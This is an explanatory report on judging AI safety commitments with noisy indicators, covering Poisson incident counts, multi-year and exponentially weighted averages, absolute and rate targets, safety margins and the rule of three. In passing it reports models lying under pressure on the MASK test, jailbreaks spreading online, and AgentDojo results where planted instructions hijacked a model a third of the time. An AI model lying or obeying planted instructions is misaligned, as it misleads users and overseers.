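# Measuring progress on AI safety commitments with noisy indicators

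## Safety commitments, indicators and yearly noise

AI safety commitments are public promises to limit harm from AI systems. AI developers make most of them, governments make some, and the best-known ones are voluntary. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) sums up as three duties: make sure products are safe before release, secure the models and systems, and earn public trust. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure and contain severe risks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

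Measuring whether safety commitments make AI safer requires an indicator, such as the number of serious incidents, a test score or a grade. These indicators vary from year to year even when safety stays the same. To account for this, evaluators can average several years, or set a target in advance and check only whether the developer has met it. The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same record, and either can give a reassuring result while safety gets worse.

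### Promises to act and promises about results

Nearly all of these commitments concern companies' conduct. The first item in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately attack a model to find where it fails. At Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies committed to publish frameworks explaining how they measure the risks of their most advanced models and which risks they would consider intolerable. The government called the package "a set of safety outcomes", and the summary in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, also uses the word "outcomes". But publishing a framework is conduct rather than an outcome, because a company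 can do it without its models causing fewer incidents.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page dates the first version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023 and an update to February 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with such a framework. The 2026 accord is also mostly about conduct. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it does not prescribe a single testing methodology, so two signatories could both comply and produce results that can't be compared. Governments make the same sort of promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen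 work on severe AI risks*, the countries at Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, but this does not yet commit them to staying below those thresholds.

Promises to act are fairly easy to check. People may argue about how good a company's framework is, but whether the company has published one does not vary by chance from year to year, so averaging over several years does not help.

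Promises about results are rarer, and noise matters most for them. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. In an internal test on biology and chemistry, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries. On MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2. Read literally, the second condition would allow a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum post about an earlier version with the same two limits, calls them "near-meaningless", arguing that compliance provides little evidence of safety. That complaint is about where xAI set the limits, so it would stand even if the company could measure both rates perfectly.

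A framework under the same title from xAI (2026), effective 30 June 2026, contains neither number. In it, xAI commits to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable in an overall judgment of the evidence. xAI does not state there whether the June text replaces the December one. Numerical limits were already unusual. METR singled out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, for emphasizing quantitative benchmarks when most others did not.

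Some promises fall between the two types. At Seoul the companies also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. Halting is conduct, but whether the duty to halt applies depends on a measurement. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks. If a developer uses a test score to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold, the duty to halt will not apply when the score falls below the threshold by chance.

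No developer appears to have publicly committed to a maximum number of incidents. This makes it harder to tell whether commitments reduce harm, since an incident count is a closer measure of harm than whether a developer has published a framework.

### Counts, scores and grades

An indicator is a figure that people use to judge whether a developer or government is keeping a commitment. Incident counts are the most direct kind. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count more than doubled in two years, which may mean that AI became less safe in the sense most people intend, that each use does harm more often. But a raw count also depends on how much people use AI and how readily they report incidents, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic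 Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

Evaluation scores come from tests that developers or outsiders run on a model, usually before release. xAI's two limits apply to these scores. Each score has its own noise, because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions and the same model may answer differently on a second run.

Scorecard grades are a step further from harm, because reviewers base them on what a company does and publishes. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 on the American grade-point scale that the institute uses, so OpenAI missed it by two hundredths of a point. One slightly more lenient reviewer could have closed that gap.

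### An invented series and the Poisson model

No real developer has both a promised limit on incidents and a long record of them, so the series below is invented. The hypothetical developer has promised no more than 8 serious incidents a year by year 8, and its usage stays constant throughout.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 14 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

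Because usage is constant, exposure (the amount of use in which incidents can occur) is the same every year, so any change in the count must come from a change in safety or from luck. Safety here means the underlying rate, which is the expected number of incidents per year for a system of this kind at this level of use. People can't observe this rate, so they have to estimate it from the count.

How much a count differs from the underlying rate depends on how incidents arise. The standard starting point is the Poisson model, which treats incidents as independent events. Suppose people hold 9 million conversations with the system in a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious incident, whatever happens in the others. The expected number of incidents is 9. Each conversation adds either 0 or 1 to the count, with variance p(1 − p), where p is one in a million, so the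 variance is almost exactly p. Because the conversations are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the yearly total is about 9 million times p, which is also 9.

In the Poisson model, then, the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between a year's count and the expected number, is the square root of the variance. A developer with an underlying rate of 9 a year will typically vary by about 3 without anything about its safety changing. The full formula, for an underlying rate λ, puts the probability of exactly k incidents at

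P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 9, the count falls between 6 and 12 in about 76% of years. It is 5 or lower in 12% of years and 10 or higher in 41%. The invented developer had 5 incidents in year 7 and 10 in year 8. A journalist could truthfully write that incidents had doubled, but a constant underlying rate of 9 could easily produce both counts. Noise can also favour the developer. A company with a constant underlying rate of 9, and so in a sense always above its limit of 8, would record 8 or fewer incidents in 46% of years.

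A single year's count gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. For a year with 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 4.8 to 18.4. Someone who knows only the figure for year 8 cannot rule out either that the developer is well within its promised limit or that it is at more than double that limit.

Across all eight years, the invented series has a mean of 9.4 and a variance of 8.6. This is close to the equal mean and variance that the Poisson model predicts for a constant rate. The rate may still have changed, because the variance ignores the order of the counts, and the higher counts in this series tend to come early. A trend test can help judge whether that order is due to chance by calculating how often a series with no real trend would show a movement this large.

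The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, but several may share one cause, such as a trick for getting round an AI model's safeguards that spreads online. The counts will then vary more than the Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. The counts also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Mengesha and colleagues note that some entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, contain hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. For a rate of 9, a typical variation of 3 is therefore better read as a minimum.

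The size of the count also matters. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the count, so chance variation is a larger share of small counts. It is about a third of the total at 9 incidents a year, but at 362, the AI Index figure for 2025, the Poisson standard deviation is about 19, or 5%. The increase of 129 over the year before is far more than Poisson noise could plausibly explain, but a steep rise in a large count is still weaker evidence than it looks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems that act on their own, built a separate incident index from several kinds of source and concluded that three annual data points cannot formally establish a statistically significant trend. That caution seems right for the AI Index too, because three values are too few to show how much such a series normally varies for reasons outside the Poisson model,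 such as a year of heavier press coverage.

### Which statistic, and which yardstick

Assessing progress on a safety commitment involves two separate choices. The first is which statistic to compute from the record, either the latest year alone or a multi-year average (the mean of the last several years, which drops the oldest year each time a new one arrives). The second is what to compare that statistic with, either an absolute target (a value fixed in advance, whatever earlier years showed) or a baseline (a past level of the same indicator). Any statistic can be compared with either one, so a developer can be held to an absolute target using a multi-year average, though people often talk as if one had to choose between the two.

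The combinations give the following results for the invented developer at the end of year 8, with the mean of years 1 to 3 as the baseline.

| Statistic | Absolute target: no more than 8 | Baseline: 11.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 8 alone: 10 | Missed by 2 | 14% lower |
| Mean of years 6 to 8: 8.0 | Met exactly | 31% lower |

Both a baseline and an absolute target can mislead. The 10 incidents in year 8 are a 29% improvement on the 14 in year 1, but double the 5 in year 7. If the baseline year was unusually bad by chance, almost any later year looks like progress. An absolute target avoids this problem but depends more heavily on complete reporting. If the developer consistently detects only half of its incidents, 10 recorded incidents mean 20 real ones, and comparing the recorded number with a target of 8 is worthless. The percentage change from the baseline is still correct. This is why Mengesha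 and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values when reporting is biased but the bias is stable. The Future of Life Institute uses both methods. Its reviewers grade companies against absolute standards, and the institute prints each company's previous grade next to the new one.

In the table's column for the absolute target, the verdict depends on the choice of statistic. Year 8 has 10 incidents and misses the target of 8, but the average of years 6 to 8, (9 + 5 + 10) / 3, is exactly 8.0 and meets it. The promise of "no more than 8 a year by year 8" sets a target and a date but doesn't specify which statistic to use. A critic will read it as a limit on the count in year 8, while the developer's lawyers may prefer to read "8 a year" as a rate, which one would naturally estimate from more than one year.

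The three-year average can be stricter than the single-year count. In year 5 the developer had 6 incidents, well under 8, but the average for years 3 to 5 was 9.3. Which rule is stricter depends on the order of good and bad years, so a developer that may choose its statistic afterwards can pick the one that makes it look better.

If the promise was about the number of incidents, the developer broke it, whether or not bad luck was the cause, because 10 is more than 8. If it was about safety, it was a promise about the underlying rate, which both statistics only estimate. The average is the steadier estimate because it draws on 24 incidents instead of 10. If the rate held constant over those three years, 24 incidents are compatible with anything from about 5.1 to 11.9 a year. That range is narrower than the one from year 8 alone, but the target of 8 is still well inside it. The average also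 describes the three years together, so if safety deteriorated during year 8, years 6 and 7 dilute the evidence of it. The result also depends on very few incidents, since one more in any of the three years would have made the developer fail on both statistics, and two fewer in year 8 would have made it pass on both.

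## What a multi-year average shows and hides

The invented developer's three-year average starts in year 3, the first year with two earlier counts to draw on.

| Year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Three-year average | 11.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The counts go up and down, while the averages fall four times in a row and then rise once. Someone who saw only the averages would think the developer improved steadily for years and then got worse. Part of that smoothness comes from removing noise, which is the purpose of averaging. The rest arises because each average shares two of its three years with the one before.

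### How averaging reduces noise

Let σ² be the variance of a single year's count around the underlying rate. If the years are independent, their variances add, so the sum of k years has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves

variance of a k-year average = σ² / k

With Poisson noise and a rate of 9 per year, a single year's count has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A three-year average has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, and a five-year average has a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so halving the noise takes four years of data and cutting it to a third takes nine.

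One of the three assumptions behind this result is that the underlying rate is stable or changes slowly, because the average estimates the mean rate over the whole window, not the current rate.

The years also have to be independent. Suppose a way around a model's safeguards appears in November and still works the following spring. Both years' counts will be high for the same reason, so averaging them removes less noise. If every pair of years in the window has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average becomes (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, the variance of the three-year average is 4.8 instead of 3.

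Finally, the definition of an incident has to stay the same throughout. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Q & A on Safety Performance Measures Final Rule*, US states had to adopt a new definition of serious injuries in their road statistics by April 2019. The agency advised them to start in January so that the whole year would be consistent, but even for states that did, the five-year averages ending in 2019 through 2022 mixed the old definition with the new one. Averaging also makes such a change harder to recognise. If an AI developer widens its definition so that the same level of safety produces 12 incidents a year instead of 9, the yearly count jumps at once and people can ask why. The three-year average rises to 10, then 11, then 12, which looks like a gradual decline in safety.

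### The year that drops out

Two successive averages differ only in the year that enters and the year that leaves, so

change in the average = (newest year − dropped year) / k

The previous year's count does not appear in this formula. In year 6 the developer's incidents rose from 6 to 9, yet the average fell from 9.3 to 8.3, because the new 9 replaced the 12 from year 3. The average can also rise when incidents fall, and people can sometimes predict this. The 5 from year 7 will leave the average in year 10, so any count above 5 in year 10 will raise the average, even if it is lower than year 9's count. If the underlying rate is a constant 9, the chance of a count above 5 is 88%. A developer that can choose when to publish its figures could wait until a bad year has left the window, then report the lower average as an improvement even if it had done nothing to reduce incidents.

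The same thing happens with real counts. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Performance Management Measures* (2016) is a rule that uses five-year averages of road deaths and injuries to assess US states. It gives these figures for pedestrians and cyclists in Kansas.

| Year | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 28 | 29 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33 |
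| Seriously injured | 105 | 98 | 91 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 97 | 104 |
| Total | 133 | 127 | 113 | 104 | 115 | 111 | 113 | 137 |
| Five-year average of total | | | | | 118.4 | 114.0 | 111.2 | 116.0 |

In 2012 the total rose by 21%, from 113 to 137, while the five-year average rose by 4.3%, from 111.2 to 116.0. The average rose by exactly a fifth of the total's increase of 24 because 2007, the year that dropped out of the average, had the same total as 2011. In 2011 the total had risen from 111 to 113, but the average fell by 2.8 because 2006, with a total of 127, dropped out.

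The muted response to 2012 may have been reasonable. Under the Poisson model, a difference of 24 between two counts of this size is about one and a half standard deviations, which chance alone would produce fairly often.

The serious injuries are more worrying. They rose every year from 2008 to 2012, from 79 to 104, an increase of almost a third. Their five-year average was 92.2 in 2009, 90.2 in 2010, 90.0 in 2011 and 92.6 in 2012, so it fell for two years while injuries were rising. If the underlying rate had not changed, five independent counts would come out in rising order only about once in 120 times, although this is weaker evidence when the run is picked out after seeing the data. By 2011, a reader of the yearly figures would have had a reason to investigate, while the average still suggested a slight improvement.

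### Lag

Suppose the underlying rate changes by the same amount b every year. A k-year average then equals the rate in the middle of its window, which is (k − 1)/2 years before the latest year. A three-year average lags by one year and a five-year average by two. If the rate is rising by 3 incidents a year, the five-year average will be about 6 incidents below the latest year's rate, even if there is little noise.

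The lag makes improving developers look worse than they are, because their averages still include earlier, worse years, and it makes developers that are getting worse look better. The invented developer's promise was about year 8, but if its rate was changing steadily, its average of 8.0 for years 6 to 8 is an estimate for year 7.

Sudden changes are even harder to see in a multi-year average. Suppose the rate has been 8 for years and then doubles to 16, perhaps because the developer releases a model that can act on its own and does more damage when it fails. Without noise, the averages would change as follows.

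| Year after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly count | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Three-year average | 10.7 | 13.3 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Five-year average | 9.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 16 |

A developer that had promised to keep its five-year average below 10 incidents a year could still be keeping that promise in the first year after its annual count doubled.

The average is less noisy than the yearly count, so a small rise in it means more, but in the first year this does not make up for the dilution. A jump of size D moves a k-year average by D/k, while the average's noise has a standard deviation of σ/√k. The jump therefore stands out from the noise √k times less clearly than it does in the yearly count. At the old rate of 8, the yearly count would be 2.8 standard deviations above normal, which is hard to dismiss. The five-year average would be only 1.3 above,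 which happens often by chance. The average shows the jump more clearly than a single year's count once it includes more than √k years of data since the jump. For a five-year average, that is the third year.

### How many years to average

A longer window has less noise and more lag. With a steady drift of b a year, the expected squared error of a k-year average, as an estimate of the latest year's rate, is the noise variance plus the square of the error from lag:

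error = σ²/k + b²(k − 1)²/4

With a noise variance of 9, two rates of drift give these errors.

| Years averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.7 a year | 9.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Drift of 3 a year | 9.0 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 22.5 | 37.8 |

If the drift is 0.7 a year, about the slope of a straight line through the invented developer's eight counts, a four-year window is best, though three years is almost as good. If the drift is 3 a year, two years is best. More generally, the best window length k is close to the solution of k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/b², so it is longer when there is more noise and shorter when change is faster.

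Nobody knows b, and people who knew how fast safety was changing would hardly need the indicator. But the table shows that averaging over too many years is the worse mistake. If the drift is 0.7, a two-year average has an error of 4.6, compared with 3.4 for a four-year average. If the drift is 3, the four-year average has an error of 22.5, compared with 6.8 for the two-year average. The shorter window is therefore safer when the drift is uncertain. A sensible approach would be to decide how fast a deterioration one needs to catch and choose the window for that speed.

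The Federal Highway Administration faced the same trade-off and consulted on it. Fifteen state transportation departments and their national association supported a five-year average. Several Californian agencies and an association of New York planning bodies thought five years might be too long. The New York group pointed out that the law was meant to measure the results of current investment, whereas a five-year average reflects past years. Washington State's transportation department preferred seven years, to control better for randomness and for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low year to be followed by a more ordinary one. The Federal Highway Administration kept five years as the best compromise for states with few deaths, where the numbers can vary widely from year to year.

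A five-year average seems defensible for roads, because a state's roads and drivers stay mostly the same from one year to the next, but it may not suit AI.

The agency's *Q & A* also suggests that states forecast their targets by drawing a trend line through five consecutive five-year averages. The five averages cover only nine years of data, and the middle year is in all of them, so an ordinary trend test that treats them as independent will detect a trend too often.

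### Exponentially weighted averages

The main alternative to a fixed window is an exponentially weighted average, which gives every past year some weight but gives recent years more. Each year the evaluator takes a fraction α of the newest count and adds 1 − α times the previous average:

new average = α × newest count + (1 − α) × previous average

With α = 0.5, the latest year has a weight of a half, the year before it a quarter, the year before that an eighth, and so on. The invented developer's series, starting from the 14 incidents in year 1, gives these results.

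| Year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year average | 11.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Exponentially weighted, α = 0.5 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 |

No year drops out, so the average can rise only when the newest count is above the previous average. In year 6 it rises because that year's 9 incidents exceed the previous average of 8.4, while the three-year average falls. In year 8 the average is 8.4, so the developer misses a target that it meets with the three-year average.

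Once the series is long enough for the starting value not to matter, an exponentially weighted average has a noise variance of σ²α/(2 − α) and lags a steady trend by (1 − α)/α years. If α is set to 2/(k + 1), these become σ²/k and (k − 1)/2, the same as for a k-year average, so exponential weighting has no advantage when the trend is steady. It does respond sooner to a jump. With α = 1/3, which corresponds to five years, a jump in the rate from 8 to 16 gives averages of 10.7, 12.4, 13.6, 14.4 and 14.9 in the first five years. These are higher than the five-year average for the first three years, equal to it in the fourth and lower after that, because exponential weighting never drops the old rate completely.

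If the underlying rate changes by independent random steps, exponential weighting with α matched to the size of the steps has, in theory, the smallest expected squared error of any weighting of the past counts. With a noise variance of 9 and steps of typically 1 incident a year, the best α is 0.28. With steps of typically 3, it is 0.62, which puts most of the weight on the latest year.

For a public commitment, the drawbacks of an exponentially weighted average are mostly practical. A journalist can check a three-year average in a few seconds, but checking an exponentially weighted one requires the whole history, a starting value and α. If the developer chooses α after seeing the counts, it can bias the result. European railway regulators also use a weighted average, but they set the weights by a different principle.

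### When models last for months

All of these calculations treat what is measured as a single system that changes gradually, but AI developers replace their systems quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks language models by an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model scores higher, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so the real turnover is somewhat slower.

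Models stay in use after they lose the lead, so retirement dates are a better guide to what people are exposed to. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its release. Claude 3 Opus had lasted 22 months. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, but kept it available to software developers. Some versions last much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of October 2026 for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

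A developer's yearly incident count mixes incidents from several models of different ages. Epoch lists six Claude Opus models released between May 2025 and May 2026. A three-year average for 2024 to 2026 would combine incidents from at least seven Opus models, several of which people can no longer use.

A safety commitment binds the company, and much of what keeps its models safe, such as its staff, testing and monitoring, carries over from one model to the next. An average over several models is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the company does that work. If the commitment is about whether the current model is safe, the average is a poor measure, because a new model can bring new abilities and new ways to fail on the day of its release. The underlying rate may then jump, although the formula for the best window assumes that it drifts slowly. This favours windows of two years or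 less, with separate counts for each major model.

However, separate counts for each model soon become too small to be useful. At a rate of 9 incidents a year, a model in use for four months would have about 3. If it has exactly 3, the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from about 1.9 to 26, so the count gives almost no information about the rate.

Reporting monthly or quarterly instead of yearly does not reduce the noise, because twelve monthly counts add up to the same yearly count, with the same variance. At a rate of 9 serious incidents a year, 47% of months would have none. About 8% of quarters would have 5 or more, over twice the expected number, so a developer whose safety never changed would have an alarming quarter roughly once every three years.

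More frequent data help with timing. Evaluators can begin a count on the day a model is released and update a twelve-month total every month instead of waiting for December. Suppose the rate doubles from 8 to 16 a year at the start of July. That calendar year's count will be 12, and the first calendar year to show the full 16 will end eighteen months after the jump. A rolling twelve-month total will reach 16 after twelve months. Monthly figures can also show whether a rise began before or after a release.

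One way to reduce noise over a short period is to count less serious incidents as well, which gives evaluators more events. If there are ten minor incidents for every serious one, a developer with 9 serious incidents a year has about 22 minor ones a quarter. Chance variation is then about 21% of the quarterly count, compared with 33% for a full year of serious incidents. The Federal Highway Administration did something similar when it combined deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians and cyclists, partly because the numbers in some states were small and volatile. This works only if the two kinds of event rise and fall together, which they did not do in Kansas in 2010. Deaths fell from 27 to 16 while serious injuries rose from 88 to 95, and the combined total fell slightly, which counted as an improvement.

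## What an absolute target shows and hides

In year 8 the invented developer's three-year average was 8.0, which counts as a success only because the developer had promised 8. An absolute target like this is attractive mainly because a developer gets no credit for starting badly.

Suppose two developers have the same usage. One goes from 40 serious incidents a year to 20, and the other goes from 5 to 6. Relative to their own baselines, the first has halved its incidents and the second has increased them by 20%. Under an absolute limit of 8 a year, the first fails and the second passes, which reflects the fact that the first developer's users still face more incidents. Setting the limit in advance also makes people debate how much harm is acceptable before they know who will pass, and anyone can understand the result without statistical training.

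However, an absolute target only gives a clear verdict if the developer accepts the result. xAI's limit on dishonesty in the MASK test had no exceptions. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be a sensible view of the risk, but an absolute target loses most of its usefulness if the developer can add an exception after seeing the score.

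### How often the verdict is wrong

Take a developer whose underlying rate is exactly 8 a year, so that it only just keeps its promise. Its chance of passing in a given year is the sum of the Poisson probabilities for 0 to 8 incidents:

P(pass) = Σ 8^k · e^(−8) / k!, for k = 0 to 8, which is 0.59

A developer whose underlying rate is 8, exactly at the limit, misses the target in 41% of years. If the underlying rate is 12, which is 50% above the limit, the developer still meets the target in 16% of years. The next table gives the chance of meeting the target at several underlying rates, with a limit of either 8 in one year or 24 over three years.

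| Underlying rate per year | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, no more than 8 | 85% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| Three years, no more than 24 | 93% | 55% | 16% | 2% |

Over the longer period, the chance of an undeserved pass falls to about 2% for the developer at 12, but the developer at 8 still misses the target 45% of the time. When a developer is exactly on the limit, its total is about as likely to land above the limit as below it, however many years are counted, so no amount of data will give a reliable verdict.

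How strongly a pass indicates a low rate also depends on the mix of developers being assessed. If half of all developers had a rate of 8 and half had a rate of 12, 79% of those that passed on a single year's data would have the lower rate. With three-year totals, 96% would.

Checking the target every year creates a different problem. Over five years, the developer at 12 has a 57% chance of passing at least once, which would let it cite a year in which it met the target. The developer at 6 is well within the limit but has only a 44% chance of passing all five times. A promise to meet the target of 8 every year is therefore much stricter than it sounds.

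All these figures assume Poisson noise. If incidents cluster, the variance exceeds the mean, and a negative binomial distribution is a common model for such counts. Under that model, with a variance twice the mean, the developer at 12 passes in 25% of single years instead of 16%, and on about 8% of three-year totals instead of 2%.

### Safety margins and who bears the errors

A regulator that worries about undeserved passes can set the pass mark below the limit, leaving a safety margin between the two. A regulator can instead set the pass mark above the limit and find fault only when the count is too high for bad luck to be a good explanation. With a limit of 8 and one year of data, a 5% standard of proof puts the strict pass mark at 3 and the lenient one at 13.

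| Chance of passing | 13 or fewer | 8 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying rate of 6 | over 99% | 85% | 15% |
| Underlying rate of 8 | 97% | 59% | 4% |
| Underlying rate of 12 | 68% | 16% | 0.2% |

With a pass mark of 13, the regulator has to prove that the developer is unsafe, and about two thirds of the time it can't, even when the rate is 12. Lowering the pass mark to 3 shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and a developer with a rate of 6 usually can't meet it. An undeserved pass harms the public through incidents that a correct verdict might have prevented. An undeserved failure mostly harms the developer, but customers also lose a product that was safe enough. Setting the pass mark at the limit divides these errors without anyone having decided how bad each one is, even though it looks neutral. If an incident can mean deaths and a failure means a few months'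 delay, the pass mark should be well below the limit.

More data reduce the margin a developer needs. To pass nine times out of ten with a mark of 3 in a single year, a developer needs an underlying rate of about 1.7. On a three-year total, the same standard of proof gives a mark of 15, and a rate of about 3.7 a year is enough to pass as often.

A developer can also keep its own margin below the limit, whatever the regulator does. If its underlying rate is exactly 8 incidents a year, it will record more than 8 in about two years out of five. To have a 95% chance of recording no more than 8 in a year, it has to reduce that rate to about 4.7. If the limit is instead 24 over three years, a rate of about 5.8 a year gives the same chance of meeting it.

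The European Union already asks for margins. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and then decide whether each risk is acceptable "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to allow for dangers that grow after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. Each company chooses the size of its margin and has to justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office. xAI's framework of June 2026 includes a "margin of security", also without a figure. An outsider can't tell from either document whether a margin resembles the step from 8 to 7 or the step from 8 to 3.

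Under the code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This is reasonable, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the extra safeguards do nothing and the model has a 16% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts is about 40%. Evaluators could prevent this by combining the results of all attempts unless the developer can show that the safeguards changed something.

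### Count targets and rate targets

The limit of 8 incidents a year is a count target, which caps the total. A rate target caps incidents per unit of exposure, such as 8 for every 9 million conversations. The two targets allow the same number of incidents if people hold 9 million conversations a year with the system, but different numbers if usage rises or falls.

| Conversations per year | 0.9 million | 9 million | 18 million | 90 million |
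|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count target: incidents allowed per million conversations | 8.9 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Rate target: incidents allowed in total | 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 80 |

A count target gets harder to meet as usage grows, because the risk per conversation has to fall at least as fast. If usage doubled every year, a developer that only just met the target in year 1 would have to cut the risk per conversation to 1/128 of its original level by year 8. A rate target lets total harm grow with usage. At 90 million conversations, a developer could have 80 serious incidents, ten times as many as before, and still meet the target.

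Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know the rate of incidents, while a government dealing with the consequences needs to know the total. The reason for growth in use also matters. If people are switching from a competitor's more dangerous product, total harm may fall across the industry while this developer's count rises, and a count target would penalise the developer. If people are using AI where they previously used nothing, the extra incidents are extra harm, which a rate target would hide. For a fast-growing company, a rate target alone seems too weak, because growth is the main way its total harm could increase.

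Usage also affects how accurate the verdict is. With a rate target and 90 million conversations, a developer whose risk is 50% above the limit expects 120 incidents and has practically no chance of recording 80 or fewer. At 0.9 million conversations, the target allows 0.8 incidents, so a single incident means failure, and a developer whose risk is exactly at the limit fails in 55% of years. Verdicts under a rate target are therefore reliable for large developers but depend mostly on chance for small ones. Regulators could give small developers longer periods, though this would add lag.

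### Targets for scores

A target for an evaluation score usually caps the share of test items on which a model misbehaves, as in xAI's former limit of 1 in 20 for restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Testers can reduce the sampling noise in a score by adding questions, which isn't possible with a yearly count of incidents. The greater weakness of a score is that it covers only the behaviour tested.

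xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) shows how far apart such scores can be for one model. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's refusal test, and with only 1% to 2% when users tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that a model carries out step by step with software tools, its violation rate was 30%. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in the material a model reads can hijack it, attacks succeeded 33% of the time. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 applied to none of these tests. If it had, the model would have passed easily as a chatbot and failed by a factor of six as an agent. A developer that chooses which score gets a limit can therefore influence the verdict as much as by choosing the level.

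Setting limits on many scores would close that gap, but more safe models would fail by chance. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Each test then needs a lower chance of error, and therefore more questions.

### Zero targets and the rule of three

The natural target for the worst outcomes is zero, since nobody wants to announce an acceptable number of disasters. But a developer can have a record of zero disasters and still pose a real risk. If its underlying rate were one disaster a year, it would have none in 37% of years.

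The largest risk that fits a clean record is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

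p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or zero complications. Eypasch and colleagues credited the rule to the Canadian statistician James Hanley, who had published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* That paper is usually cited as the source, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the first discussion in medical literature to 1975 and describes the rule's origin as unknown.

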